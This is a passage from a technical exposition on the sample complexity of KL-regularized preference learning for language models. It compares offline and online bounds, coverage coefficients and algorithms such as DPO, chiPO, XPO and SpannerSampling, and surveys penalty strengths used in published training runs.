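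In the running example, D²_π* is 117, while D² is 1,000. Most of this reduction would occur even without pessimism, because the KL penalty already limits every candidate policy's probability for D to at most 129 times the reference probability. Wu and colleagues use this limit to prove a 1/ε rate for offline greedy learning, with a bound that Ji and colleagues summarize as ηe^η log N/ε.

Pessimism helps far more when π* is well covered and other candidates are not. In the earlier example with two equally good responses, π_ref gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and π* equals π_ref. D²_π* is 2, but at η = 10 a greedy learner that badly overestimates the rare response could make it 957 times as likely as under π_ref.

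### The factor that remains

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can avoid paying for coverage. For any C between 2 and e^(η/4), some problem with C_cov(π*) of at most C requires at least on the order of

C log N × min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

ratings, once ε is small enough. An earlier lower bound by Foster and colleagues showed only that the count must be at least of order C_cov(π*), whatever the value of ε.

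A rough version of the argument uses S prompts with two responses each. For each prompt, the reference policy gives one response a probability of about 1/C, but that response's reward is high enough for π* to choose it about half the time. The learner gets about n/(SC) of the n ratings for each such response, which leaves its reward uncertain by about √(SC/n). The squared-error formula then gives a regret of about ηSC/n, and an offline learner cannot collect more ratings of these rare responses to reduce it.

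In those problems log N grows with the number of prompts only, so the bound leaves open how the count depends on K. Ji and colleagues settle this for unrelated rewards. Writing C for C_cov(π*), they show that the smallest achievable loss in the worst case is, up to logarithms,

- √(SKC/n) while n is below about η²SKC, and
- ηSKC/n once n is above it.

These correspond to SKC/ε² and ηSKC/ε ratings. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses each, C = 10 and η = 10, the change comes at ten million ratings. Increasing the number of ratings from one million to ten million lowers the loss from 0.32 to about 0.1, and increasing it to 100 million lowers the loss to 0.01.

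The upper bound follows from the squared error on each response to a prompt, which is about 1 divided by the number of ratings for that pair. That number is n times the pair's probability in the data. Averaging the error over π* cancels the prompt probabilities and leaves the sum of π*/π_ref over all prompts and responses, divided by n. Each of the SK terms in the sum is at most C, so the bound is about SKC/n. This is smaller by a factor of SK than the general KL-PCB bound gives here, because that bound's penalty must account for the whole function class at once.

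The rate in the slow regime has a factor of K that the usual rate for plain reward, √(SC/n), lacks. This factor comes from ties between responses. For example, if the reference policy is uniform over 30 responses, ten of them tied for best, a learner judged on plain reward can aim for just one of the ten, which gives a coverage coefficient of 30. The KL-regularized optimum spreads over all ten, however weak the penalty, and its coefficient is 3. The extra factor of K therefore largely offsets the smaller C, and does not mean that the penalty has made the problem harder.

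### Other penalties

KL divergence is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages f(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses a drawn from π_ref, for some convex function f. For KL(π‖π_ref), f(x) = x log x, whose second derivative 1/x shrinks as the ratio x grows. The penalty therefore has little curvature where π makes a response that is rare under π_ref much more likely.

If the second derivative of f never falls below some α > 0, Zhao and colleagues show that coverage drops out altogether. Ordinary least squares with no pessimism needs on the order of η log N/(αε) ratings, and a lower bound matches this. Their main example is the chi-squared divergence, with f(x) = (x − 1)²/2 and α = 1. Its optimal policy is

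π(a) = π_ref(a) × max(0, 1 + η(R(a) − λ)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An error in a reward changes the policy in proportion to π_ref(a), so the loss depends on the average squared error under π_ref, which is what the data control.

The opposite case is the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π), for which f(x) = −log x and the second derivative is 1/x². Its optimum is π_ref(a)/(η(λ − R(a))), with λ above the largest reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, obtain the first 1/ε rate for this penalty. Pessimism no longer guarantees that the average error is largest at π*, so they bound the loss directly through convex duality:

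loss ≤ 2η Σ_a π_ref(a) (π*(a)/π_ref(a))² δ(a)².

The ratio is squared here, whereas it appears to the first power with the reverse divergence. The resulting sample counts are ηC_cov(π*)D²_π* log N/ε in general and ηSK C_cov(π*)²/ε for unrelated rewards.

In the running example at η = 5, the three penalties lead to very different targets:

| Penalty | Optimal probability of D | Expected reward | Largest ratio to π_ref | Factor multiplying η log N/ε |
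|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.006 | 0.055 | 5.9 | 1 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.106 | 0.180 | 106 | 117 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.794 | 0.800 | 794 | 631,000 |

Much, but not all, of the chi-squared penalty's advantage comes from a target that stays close to π_ref. Weakening that penalty to η ≈ 25 raises the expected reward to 0.18, the same as for KL(π‖π_ref), and the bound is then 25 log N/ε, compared with 585 log N/ε for KL. However, ε measures loss in a different objective in each bound.

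The figure for the forward divergence may be far too high. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ηSK/ε using a uniform reference policy, so it remains open whether the squared ratio is necessary. They also show that, for two responses, a weak enough forward penalty brings back the slow rate.

In Zhao and colleagues' simulations with linear rewards, reference policies with worse coverage gave a consistently larger loss under KL(π‖π_ref), but nearly the same loss as the others under the chi-squared penalty once the sample was large. The contrast was weaker in a test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, where the gap under KL also closed as data accumulated. Coverage varied little in that test, since one reference policy was uniform and the other put half its probability on a single action, which only halves the probability of the remaining actions.

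### Fresh responses without fresh ratings

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common offline method. Inverting the closed form gives

R(a) = (1/η) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + constant,

so every policy implies a set of rewards, and DPO chooses the policy whose implied rewards best explain the comparisons. Song and colleagues compare it with what they call online RLHF, which fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then maximizes J using responses from the current policy. No person rates these responses. The reward model scores them, and they let the learner apply the KL penalty to whatever the policy now produces.

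Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref never produces the third. Suppose π* gives the other two a probability of ½ each, η = 5, and DPO's implied rewards for both are too low by 0.01. Each then has probability ½ × e^(−0.05), or about 0.476, and the third response gets the remaining 4.9%. The squared error on the data is only 0.0001, but the KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, so J is −∞. In practice the comparisons constrain DPO even less, because they determine only the ratio between the first two probabilities and don't constrain the third.

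Online RLHF avoids this as long as its reward model gives bounded scores. The KL penalty then keeps the policy inside the KL ball that defines C_ρ, and the loss is at most of order C_ρ times the root-mean-square reward error. The same bound holds for DPO with global coverage C_GL in place of local coverage C_ρ, and Song and colleagues show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Both bounds are linear in the error, so they give the slow 1/ε² rate. In the running example, C_ρ and C_GL are both 1,000, so the theorem gives online RLHF no advantage.

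Language models give every response some probability, so the divergence is large but finite. To limit it, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO objective and computes that penalty on unrated responses from the current policy. In summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49 nats. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still won less often than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard online RLHF algorithm. The gains on chat were smaller. When used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model.

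### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Over-optimization occurs when a policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty cannot reliably prevent it offline. They measure reward without the KL penalty, and their goal is for the learner to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover.

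The coverage coefficient for a policy π is C^π = E_π[π(a)/π_ref(a)], which is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. If the root mean squared reward error on the data is e, the error under π is at most about e√(C^π). A penalty of βC^π offsets this error for every policy, because e√(C^π) − βC^π is at most e²/(4β). A KL penalty does not guarantee this, because C^π can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is moderate.

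Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO objective with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. For a suitable β, the learned policy comes within ε of the reward of a policy π after about C^π log N/ε² comparisons, where N is now the number of candidate policies. This count omits a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range; such a factor is usual for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

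An example with four responses illustrates the difference. π_ref gives probability ½ to a safe response with reward ½, and probability 1/2,000 to each of two rare responses. The learner knows that one rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. The fourth response has reward 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then favour the wrong one. If it does, DPO with η = 2 log n (about 13.8) gives that response half its probability and has an expected reward 0.25 below the safe response's. χPO with β = 1/√n gives it 0.8% and has an expected reward 0.004 below.

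DPO at η = log n earns only 0.03 less than the safe response in this example, so the example alone does not show that the KL penalty fails. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no choice of η works.

They also compared the two methods on the summarization task, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
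|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The gaps at β = 0.005 are large partly because χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's for the same β. The results are better evidence that χPO is robust to a badly chosen penalty or too much training than that it performs better when both methods are well tuned.

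These findings are compatible with the fast rate for KL-PCB, which explicitly subtracts its uncertainty and whose rate is for KL-regularized loss. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF, which doesn't subtract uncertainty, has no meaningful guarantee when the data cover only π*. Subtracting uncertainty is hard with a neural reward model because it requires finding, for every response, the largest disagreement among all reward functions that fit the data. χPO avoids this calculation because it needs only the policy's own probabilities.

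When preferences do not come from rewards, covering one policy may not be enough. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which π_ref covers an optimal policy to within a factor of 2, yet every offline algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however much data it has. A policy's quality in these problems depends on how it performs against every possible opponent, including those the data do not cover. The offline result of Wu and colleagues for general preferences avoids this problem because their opponent is also subject to a KL penalty, which keeps it within a factor of e^η of π_ref.

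### What fresh ratings buy

Fresh ratings change how coverage enters the count. Offline, it multiplies the 1/ε term. In the two-stage algorithm, which collects its second batch from an improved policy, it is a separate term that does not depend on ε. With the running example's η = 5 and log N = 13.9, and constants left out, the two bounds compare as follows:

| ε | Fixed data with pessimism | Two batches | Ratio |
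|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 270,000 | 349,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 811,000 | 354,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 8.1 million | 416,000 | 19 |
| 0.0002 | 41 million | 693,000 | 58 |

As ε shrinks, the ratio approaches 117, the value of D²_π*. Above ε ≈ 0.023, about half the untrained reference policy's loss, the fixed dataset has the better guarantee, so fresh ratings matter here mainly to a developer who wants high accuracy. Loose offline analysis can't fully explain the advantage of fresh ratings, because D² is finite on the hard problems used to prove the offline lower bound. On those problems, for small enough ε, two batches need fewer ratings than any offline algorithm, by a factor of order C_cov(π*).

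For one prompt with K unrelated responses, the online bound of Ji and colleagues corresponds to about ηK/ε ratings, up to logarithmic factors, compared with ηKC_cov(π*)/ε offline. In the running example, the exact offline sum is 117, about 29 times the K = 4 in the online bound. With a uniform reference policy, the sum equals K for any π*, so collecting fresh ratings gives no improvement beyond logarithmic factors.

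Greedy learners have no such advantage in the existing bounds. Their guarantee contains e^η when all the ratings come from π_ref and e^(2η) when they come from the learner's own past policies.

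## What does low KL-regularized regret say about reward?

All these bounds compare the learner with π*, which the KL penalty keeps close to the reference policy. In the running example at η = 5, π* earns a reward of 0.18 out of a possible 1. A learner that plays π* from the first round has no KL-regularized regret, but its reward regret is 0.82 per round, or 8,200 over 10,000 rounds. Ji and colleagues note in their paper on online regret that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularized regret might therefore not have the best possible reward regret.

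### Converting one regret into the other

For one prompt, let R_max be the highest reward and p the total probability that π_ref gives to the responses that earn it. Compare π* with a policy that samples from π_ref but keeps only those best responses. Its probabilities are those of π_ref divided by p, so its KL divergence from π_ref is log(1/p). Since π* maximizes J, it does at least as well:

E_π*[R] − (1/η) KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ R_max − (1/η) log(1/p).

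The KL term on the left is never negative, so removing it can only raise the left side. This leaves

R_max − E_π*[R] ≤ log(1/p)/η.

With many prompts, the right side becomes the average of log(1/p) divided by η. The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most log C, where C is the response coverage. The same steps work for any policy π, with its loss J(π*) − J(π) added on the right. Summing over T rounds gives

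reward regret ≤ KL-regularized regret + T log C/η.

The last term grows linearly in T for any fixed η. In the running example log C is 6.91, so at η = 5 the bound allows a shortfall of 1.38 per round, which is more than the whole reward range. To guarantee that π* is within ε of the best reward, we need η = (log C)/ε, which is 69 for ε = 0.1. Huang and colleagues also conclude in their 2026 paper that the penalty coefficient 1/η has to shrink in proportion to ε.

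The fast rate disappears at this point. Zhao and colleagues show that regret of order η log T corresponds to a sample count of order η/ε, up to logarithms. Substituting log C/ε for η gives log C/ε², which is the ordinary rate. For KL-UCB, choosing η to balance the two terms of the regret bound gives a total of order √(dT log C log(NT)), so the √T dependence also returns.

The running example doesn't need η as large as 69. There, π* already earns 0.9 at η ≈ 9.8, because the second-best response has a much lower reward than the best. The bound must also hold when the two rewards are close. Suppose π_ref gives a response with reward 1 once in a thousand times and one with reward 0.9 otherwise. At η = 69, π* chooses about evenly between them and falls short of the maximum reward by 0.05, which is half the bound.

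If the best response leads by a known margin Δ, then π* gives all the others a total probability of at most e^(−ηΔ)/p. Setting η to log(1/(pε))/Δ reduces this bound to ε. This η is 18 in the running example, and it grows only with log(1/ε), so the sample count stays close to 1/ε. But ordinary bandit algorithms also have logarithmic regret when the margin is fixed, so the KL penalty isn't the reason for the low sample count.

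The conversion does preserve a mild dependence on coverage. If π_ref gave D a probability of 10^−12 instead of 10^−3, log C would rise from 6.9 to 27.6 and the learner would need four times as many ratings, whereas a bound proportional to C would rise by a factor of a billion.

Among the algorithms discussed so far, only KL-UCB has this advantage. In the two-stage algorithm, the first batch becomes D² log² C log N/ε², which still contains the full coverage coefficient. The greedy factor e^(2η) becomes C^(2/ε), or 10^60 for the running example at ε = 0.1. An ordinary optimistic algorithm, which ignores π_ref, has √T reward regret that does not depend on C. The extra factor of log C is therefore best attributed to keeping the penalty, which a developer may want for other reasons.

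### Penalty strengths in published training runs

A weak penalty makes π* a good target but weakens the guarantees for learning it. Which side of this trade-off real training is on depends on η times the reward range, and published settings directly give only η.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, with a KL coefficient of β = 0.02, so η = 50. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its reward model, which follows the Bradley–Terry model, so its reward gaps are log-odds. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and labelers judged independently, the better response would win 84% of comparisons, which implies a gap of 1.6. The range of rewards over all possible responses must be wider, so η times the range is at least about 80.

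Many later runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division changes the effective KL penalty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. When half the group is correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between a correct and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 2. When one answer in 16 is correct, the gap grows to 4.1. The same β is therefore a weaker penalty on harder prompts, and its strength changes as the model improves.

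The table uses a gap of 1.6 for InstructGPT and 2 for the runs with GRPO-style normalization. The products are rough, but the differences between them are larger than the error.

| Training run | β | η | η × gap | e^(η × gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's mathematics model, 2024 | 0.04 | 25 | 50 | 10^22 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.02 | 50 | 80 | 10^35 |
| Retraining of OLMo 2 1B, 2026 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 10^87 |
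| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10^869 |
| Euston, 2026 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10^869 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 2026 | none | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The OLMo 2 row shows how easy it is to misread the reward scale. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists a coefficient of 0.01 and a reward of ten times the verifier's score, with group-normalized advantages. If the normalization divides by the standard deviation, the factor of ten cancels and the product is 200, as in the table. If it only subtracts the average, the product is 1,000. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that the output ranges of reward models can also differ greatly between training settings, yet its experiments used β = 0.05 for most reward models. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, a weaker penalty of 0.0325 worked better.

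The KL terms also differ. InstructGPT subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that the two methods estimate the divergence with different formulas. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the GRPO version because its gradient was biased. The same coefficient may therefore pull the policy toward the reference more strongly in one run than in another.

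### What those strengths mean for the bounds

At these settings, the reward of π* is usually close to the best available. With a product of 2,000, even if π_ref gives the best responses a total probability of only 10^−12, π*'s reward falls short of the best by at most 1.4% of the gap between right and wrong. The comparator in the running example at η = 5 is poor because its penalty is far stronger than in most real training. Stronger penalties do reduce reward in practice. When OpenAI's researchers raised β to 2 (η = 0.5) on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly.

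The fast rates are harder to apply to these runs. In the single-prompt theory, logarithmic regret requires η below about √(T/K) for rewards between 0 and 1, so the number to compare with this threshold is η × gap. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, and a product of 80 is below the threshold only if K is less than 40. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 10,400 training steps of 512 responses, or 5.3 million responses in total, for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. A product of 2,000 is then below the threshold only if K is 1. Both calculations make the threshold too easy to meet, because they treat the whole run as if it concerned a single prompt. InstructGPT's episodes covered about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight episodes each. These runs could achieve logarithmic regret only if the reward function carries over from one prompt and response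 to another.

The penalty also reduces the number of ratings needed only when ε is below 1/η. For InstructGPT, this threshold is 0.02 in log-odds, the difference between winning 50% and 50.5% of comparisons. For R1-Zero, it corresponds to 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on prompts the model answers correctly half the time. Few developers would notice an improvement that small.

The exponential factors make the greedy bounds uninformative. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so a uniform reference policy would limit the likelihood ratio to about 10^470 even without a KL penalty, which is a tighter limit than 10^869. For DeepSeek-R1, the limit doesn't apply to the original model, because training replaced the reference policy every 400 steps.

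### Training without the penalty

Several recent recipes leave the KL term out, so η is infinite and only reward regret remains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes it throughout, including in the stage that uses a reward model trained on human preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five runs on software, tool use and other tasks with neither a KL nor an entropy term. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a science and mathematics model, omits the KL term because the reference model would not fit in the memory of two GPUs alongside the policy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero because earlier work found that the penalty can hurt when the reward is exact. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty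 or none.

The practice isn't universal. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, keeps a KL coefficient of 0.001, which it describes as low. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that GRPO without a KL term collapses when the only reward comes at the end of a task, with errors rising during training. But the penalty in that experiment pulls toward the policy that produced the latest batch, so it steadies the updates without defining a fixed π*. The KL terms in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead measure the final model's distance from more than ten specialist models that it learns to imitate.

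Without a penalty, any policy that produces only best responses is optimal, however narrow its output. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls KL regularization a prerequisite for an optimal policy that isn't degenerate. But training usually stops long before it reaches an optimum, and a short run can keep the policy near its starting point even without a penalty. In *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), the measured KL divergence stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps with the penalty disabled. If that is the total per response, it limits reward tightly, because in the running example no policy within 0.3 nats of π_ref earns more than about 0.12. If it is an average per token, a 100-token response could accumulate nearly 30 nats, well above the 6.91 needed to always answer D.

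Some developers have chosen the KL coefficient to produce a desired KL from π_ref. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers informally chose a coefficient that gave a KL range they considered reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. In such a case, η is a means of reaching a certain distance from π_ref, and the final policy may be far from the π* that η defines.

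### Judging only the top-ranked response

KL-regularized regret counts errors in the probability of every response, but a developer may only want the learned reward to identify the best one. Kang proposes a different measure, temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response with the highest learned reward, averaged over prompts. In the earlier example where the learner puts D's reward at 0.9 instead of 1, the KL-regularized loss is 0.0018, but the temperature-zero regret is zero because D still ranks first.

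Kang proves much faster rates for the same greedy learners under this measure. With a fixed set of comparisons between responses from π_ref, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Online, the total regret stays below a constant for any number of rounds. The theorems assume realizability, a compact class of reward functions and a uniform margin, meaning that for every function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response's reward exceeds every other response's by at least a fixed Δ > 0.

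Because of the margin, a candidate reward function has either no regret or at least some fixed amount. Compactness then implies that every candidate with regret fits the comparisons worse than the true reward, by at least a fixed γ on average. The probability that such a candidate still fits best after n comparisons shrinks like e^(−cn), with c proportional to γ². The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

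Online learning also needs a continuing supply of informative comparisons. The KL penalty guarantees this by limiting likelihood ratios, but the constant in the guarantee can be very large. For pairwise comparisons, it contains e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute value of a reward after subtracting its average under π_ref. At η = 5 and B = 1, e^(8ηB) is about 10^17.

The offline theorem has no such factor, but coverage still matters through γ. In the running example, suppose one candidate function gives D a reward of 0 and the correct reward to everything else. Only about one pair in 500 includes D, so this candidate fits the comparisons only 0.0002 worse on average than the correct function. The theorem then needs more than ten billion comparisons to give a useful guarantee. A direct test between the two candidates would need only tens of thousands, so most of that number comes from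 the proof technique.

Temperature-zero regret also leaves out the reward lost during online training, when people still see responses from the randomized policy. And it doesn't count the work of finding the top-ranked response after training, which can take many draws if π_ref rarely produces that response.

### Does text have a uniform margin?

Kang's simulation gives some idea of how demanding the condition is. It uses six possible responses and 20,000 prompts, with rewards that depend on five features of each. The program generated random problems until it found one where the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt, which took 47 attempts. On that problem, with η between 1 and 3, the temperature-zero regret of greedy learning fell to nearly zero well before round 100. With fixed data of up to 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fitted the regret better than 1/n did (R² of 0.875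 against 0.656 on a log scale).

The best response is less likely to have a clear margin over the second best when there are more responses. As a rough model, suppose the rewards of K responses are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best leads by at least 0.1 with probability 0.9^K, which is 53% for six responses and about 0.003% for a hundred. Real responses are not independent, which makes near-ties more likely, because changing one word of a good answer usually produces another good answer. InstructGPT's labelers ranked only four to nine responses at a time, and the interface still encouraged ties for outputs of similar quality. Training then dropped the tied pairs, so a reward model's data can make the best responses look more clearly separated than raters found them.

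Kang defends the margin by arguing that people may not reliably distinguish very small differences in reward. That is a good reason to accept either of two nearly equal responses, but the theorem requires that there be no such pair among the highest-reward responses.

The requirement that every candidate function have a margin is even harder to meet. In some classes, one candidate can be changed continuously into another, as with a neural network whose weights may take any value in a range. If two such candidates rank different responses first on some prompt, a function along the way must have a tie for first place, so it has no margin. A connected class can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members agree on the best responses, which leaves nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the class used in the simulation violates the condition because it includes a function that gives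 every response the same reward.

With finitely many prompts, it would be enough to make the weaker assumption that the true reward has a margin Δ. Any function that ranks the wrong response first must then be wrong by at least Δ/2 somewhere, and compactness again ensures that it fits the comparisons measurably worse. This probably explains why the simulation succeeded. The condition is most natural for problems with a checkable final answer, if we count all texts that reach the same answer as one response, because the reward of a right answer is then 1 higher than that of any wrong one. For open-ended writing, Δ may be tiny, and if two responses' rewards differ by 0.01, it takes tens of thousands of comparisons of that pair to separate them before the exponential decay begins.

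## How large is the effective action space?

A response of H tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens is one of V^H possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 1,000 tokens long, V^H is about 10^4699. If every response had its own unrelated reward, the lower bound for K arms would imply that learning is infeasible. Bounds for language models therefore replace V^H with a smaller number, which could be the number of responses people must rate, the number the model must generate, or the number with enough probability under the reference policy to matter. These numbers can differ greatly. For example, a learner may need only a few thousand ratings but have to generate billions of responses to find the ones worth rating.

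### Ratings

If rewards are linear in d known features and ratings carry no noise, then rating d responses with linearly independent features determines the reward of every other response. Noise raises the number of ratings needed, but that number still doesn't depend on how many responses are possible. The same holds in ordinary bandits. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes SpannerIGW, an algorithm that explores a small set of actions whose features roughly represent those of all the others. It gives an action less probability the further its estimated reward falls below the best. Its regret is of order √T times a polynomial in d, and in tests with thousands to millions of actions it typically did better than earlier methods.

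A learner that knows the form of the reward may still fail to try the right responses. In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, gets a comparison and refits the policy by DPO, so it explores only through the policy's own randomness. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail even when there are only two possible responses. For any η above about 11.5, there is a reference policy for which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½e^(η/8) rounds. That is about 260 rounds at η = 50, 134,000 at η = 100 and 10^54 at η = 1,000.

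π_ref rarely produces the better response, and until the learner draws it, every comparison sets the common response against itself and carries no information. According to Foster and colleagues, online DPO can need min(C_cov(π*), e^(ηB)) ratings for rewards up to B. For the same reason, some exponential factor in the bounds is probably unavoidable for greedy learners with comparison feedback, a question Wu and colleagues had left open. Their learner takes its second response from π_ref, which doesn't help if π_ref rarely produces the better response. Xie and colleagues note that offline DPO, which takes both responses from π_ref, fails in the same way.

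Their own algorithm, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref and adds one term to the DPO loss. The term is α Σ log π(ãᵢ), where the ãᵢ are the responses drawn from π_ref so far and α is a weight. Minimizing the loss then pushes down the probability of responses that π_ref already produces. This is a form of optimism, as we can see by rearranging the closed form of π*:

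(1/η) log Z = R(a) − (1/η) log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)).

The left side is J(π*), so the right side must be the same for every response. In the running example at η = 5, it is 0.068 whether we use A or D. Any other policy implies an estimate of the optimal value in the same way, and the estimate is higher when the policy gives less probability to typical responses. The extra term therefore favours policies that imply a high achievable value, while the DPO loss keeps them consistent with the comparisons. KL-UCB's bonus has a similar purpose, but XPO does not need to compute the uncertainty of each response.

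XPO needs on the order of C log N/ε² comparisons, where N is the number of candidate policies and C is their coverability. Coverability is the smallest C for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate gives it. That distribution need not be π_ref, and the learner doesn't have to know it. For one prompt, C is the sum, over all responses, of the largest probability that any candidate gives the response. In the running example at η = 5, the candidates built from rewards between 0 and 1 give responses A to D probabilities of at most 0.999, 0.936, 0.574 and 0.129. These add up to a coverability of 2.64, while C_GL is 1,000.

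The automatic limit on likelihood ratios also keeps C at most e^η, regardless of the number of responses. But if the rewards of different responses are unrelated, the bound still depends on that number through log N. A linear reward class removes this dependence too, and Foster and colleagues state XPO's requirement for that class as d²/ε². With d = 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, this is ten billion before constants, but it doesn't depend on response length.

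With comparison feedback, XPO's count contains a factor of e^(4B), which is about 55 for B = 1 and about 10^17 for B = 10. Xie and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could avoid such a factor, and Chen and colleagues showed that one can by proving a polynomial bound. The extra term also makes the training objective non-convex, even with linear rewards, so a training run may not find the policy that the theorem assumes.

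### A cost for finding responses

Foster and colleagues count generated responses separately from ratings. In their model, the learner doesn't know the features in advance and must query a sampling oracle, which returns a response and its features. The weak oracle samples only from π_ref, while the strong oracle samples from the policy proportional to π_ref(a) exp(ηθ·φ(a)) for any θ the learner submits. The number of queries is a proxy for computing time, since each query generates a response.

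Their lower bound uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. Consider any algorithm that solves all problems of this kind with rewards in a range of 1 and C_cov(π*) of at most C. It must either rate at least an eighth of all possible responses or make on the order of

min( e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C )

oracle queries. This holds even with the strong oracle.

One way to find the hidden response is to sample from π_ref until it appears, which takes about C_cov(π*) draws. The other is to guess a θ and sample from the policy it defines. Let θ* be the hidden response's feature vector. A guess whose inner product with θ* is below 1/η multiplies that response's weight by at most e, so it helps little. In high dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to θ*, and a random unit vector reaches an inner product of 1/η with probability at most e^(−d/(2η²)), which matches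 the first term of the bound.

For a given η, the bound is largest once the number of features d is at least η³. At η = 10, this requires 1,000 features and gives a bound of about 150 queries. At η = 20, it requires 8,000 features and gives 22,000 queries, and at η = 50, it requires 125,000 features and gives 7 × 10^10 queries. With 1,000 features at η = 50, the first term is 1.2, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

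It also covers only learners that find responses by sampling. If a person writes a good response, or a stronger model supplies one, the learner gets it without a query.

### SpannerSampling

With the weak oracle alone, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs a number of queries polynomial in C_cov(π*), but its number of ratings does not depend on coverage. It first looks for responses with unfamiliar features. For each new prompt, it draws pairs of responses from π_ref and computes vᵀΣ⁻¹v for each pair, where v is the difference between the two feature vectors, Σ is λI plus the sum of vvᵀ over all the pairs rated so far, and λ is a small constant. The result is large if v points in a direction that the rated pairs have not covered. If it exceeds a threshold ν², the algorithm gets ratings for both responses, adds vvᵀ to Σ and goes on to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards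 the pair unrated.

The algorithm rates only a limited number of pairs, however many it draws. Each rated pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which is more than 1 + ν². If feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant after n rated pairs can't exceed (λ + 4n/d)^d, so n is at most of order d/ν², up to logarithms. Foster and colleagues set ν² to about 1/(η²d) for rewards up to 1, which limits the number of rated pairs to about η²d². To find the rare directions that π* uses, the algorithm may have to draw many times C_cov(π*) pairs, but it leaves nearly all of them unrated.

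The exploration phase then repeats three steps:

1. It fits θ to all the ratings by least squares.
2. It draws a response a′ from π_ref, and another response a from a policy proportional to π_ref(a) exp(ηg(a)). Here g(a) is the estimated reward of a minus that of a′, or zero if the rated pairs from the first phase do not cover the direction between them.
3. It gets ratings for both responses.

Setting g to zero prevents an overestimate from making a rare response far more likely. SpannerSampling doesn't need KL-UCB's bonus because its earlier search found the directions that π* is likely to use. For most prompts, its policy stays within a factor of order C_cov(π*) of π_ref, so SpannerSampling can produce responses by rejection sampling.

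For rewards up to 1 and ε ≤ 1/η, the guarantee, up to logarithms, is

- ηd²/ε ratings, and
- C_cov(π*) η² (ηd²/ε)² oracle queries.

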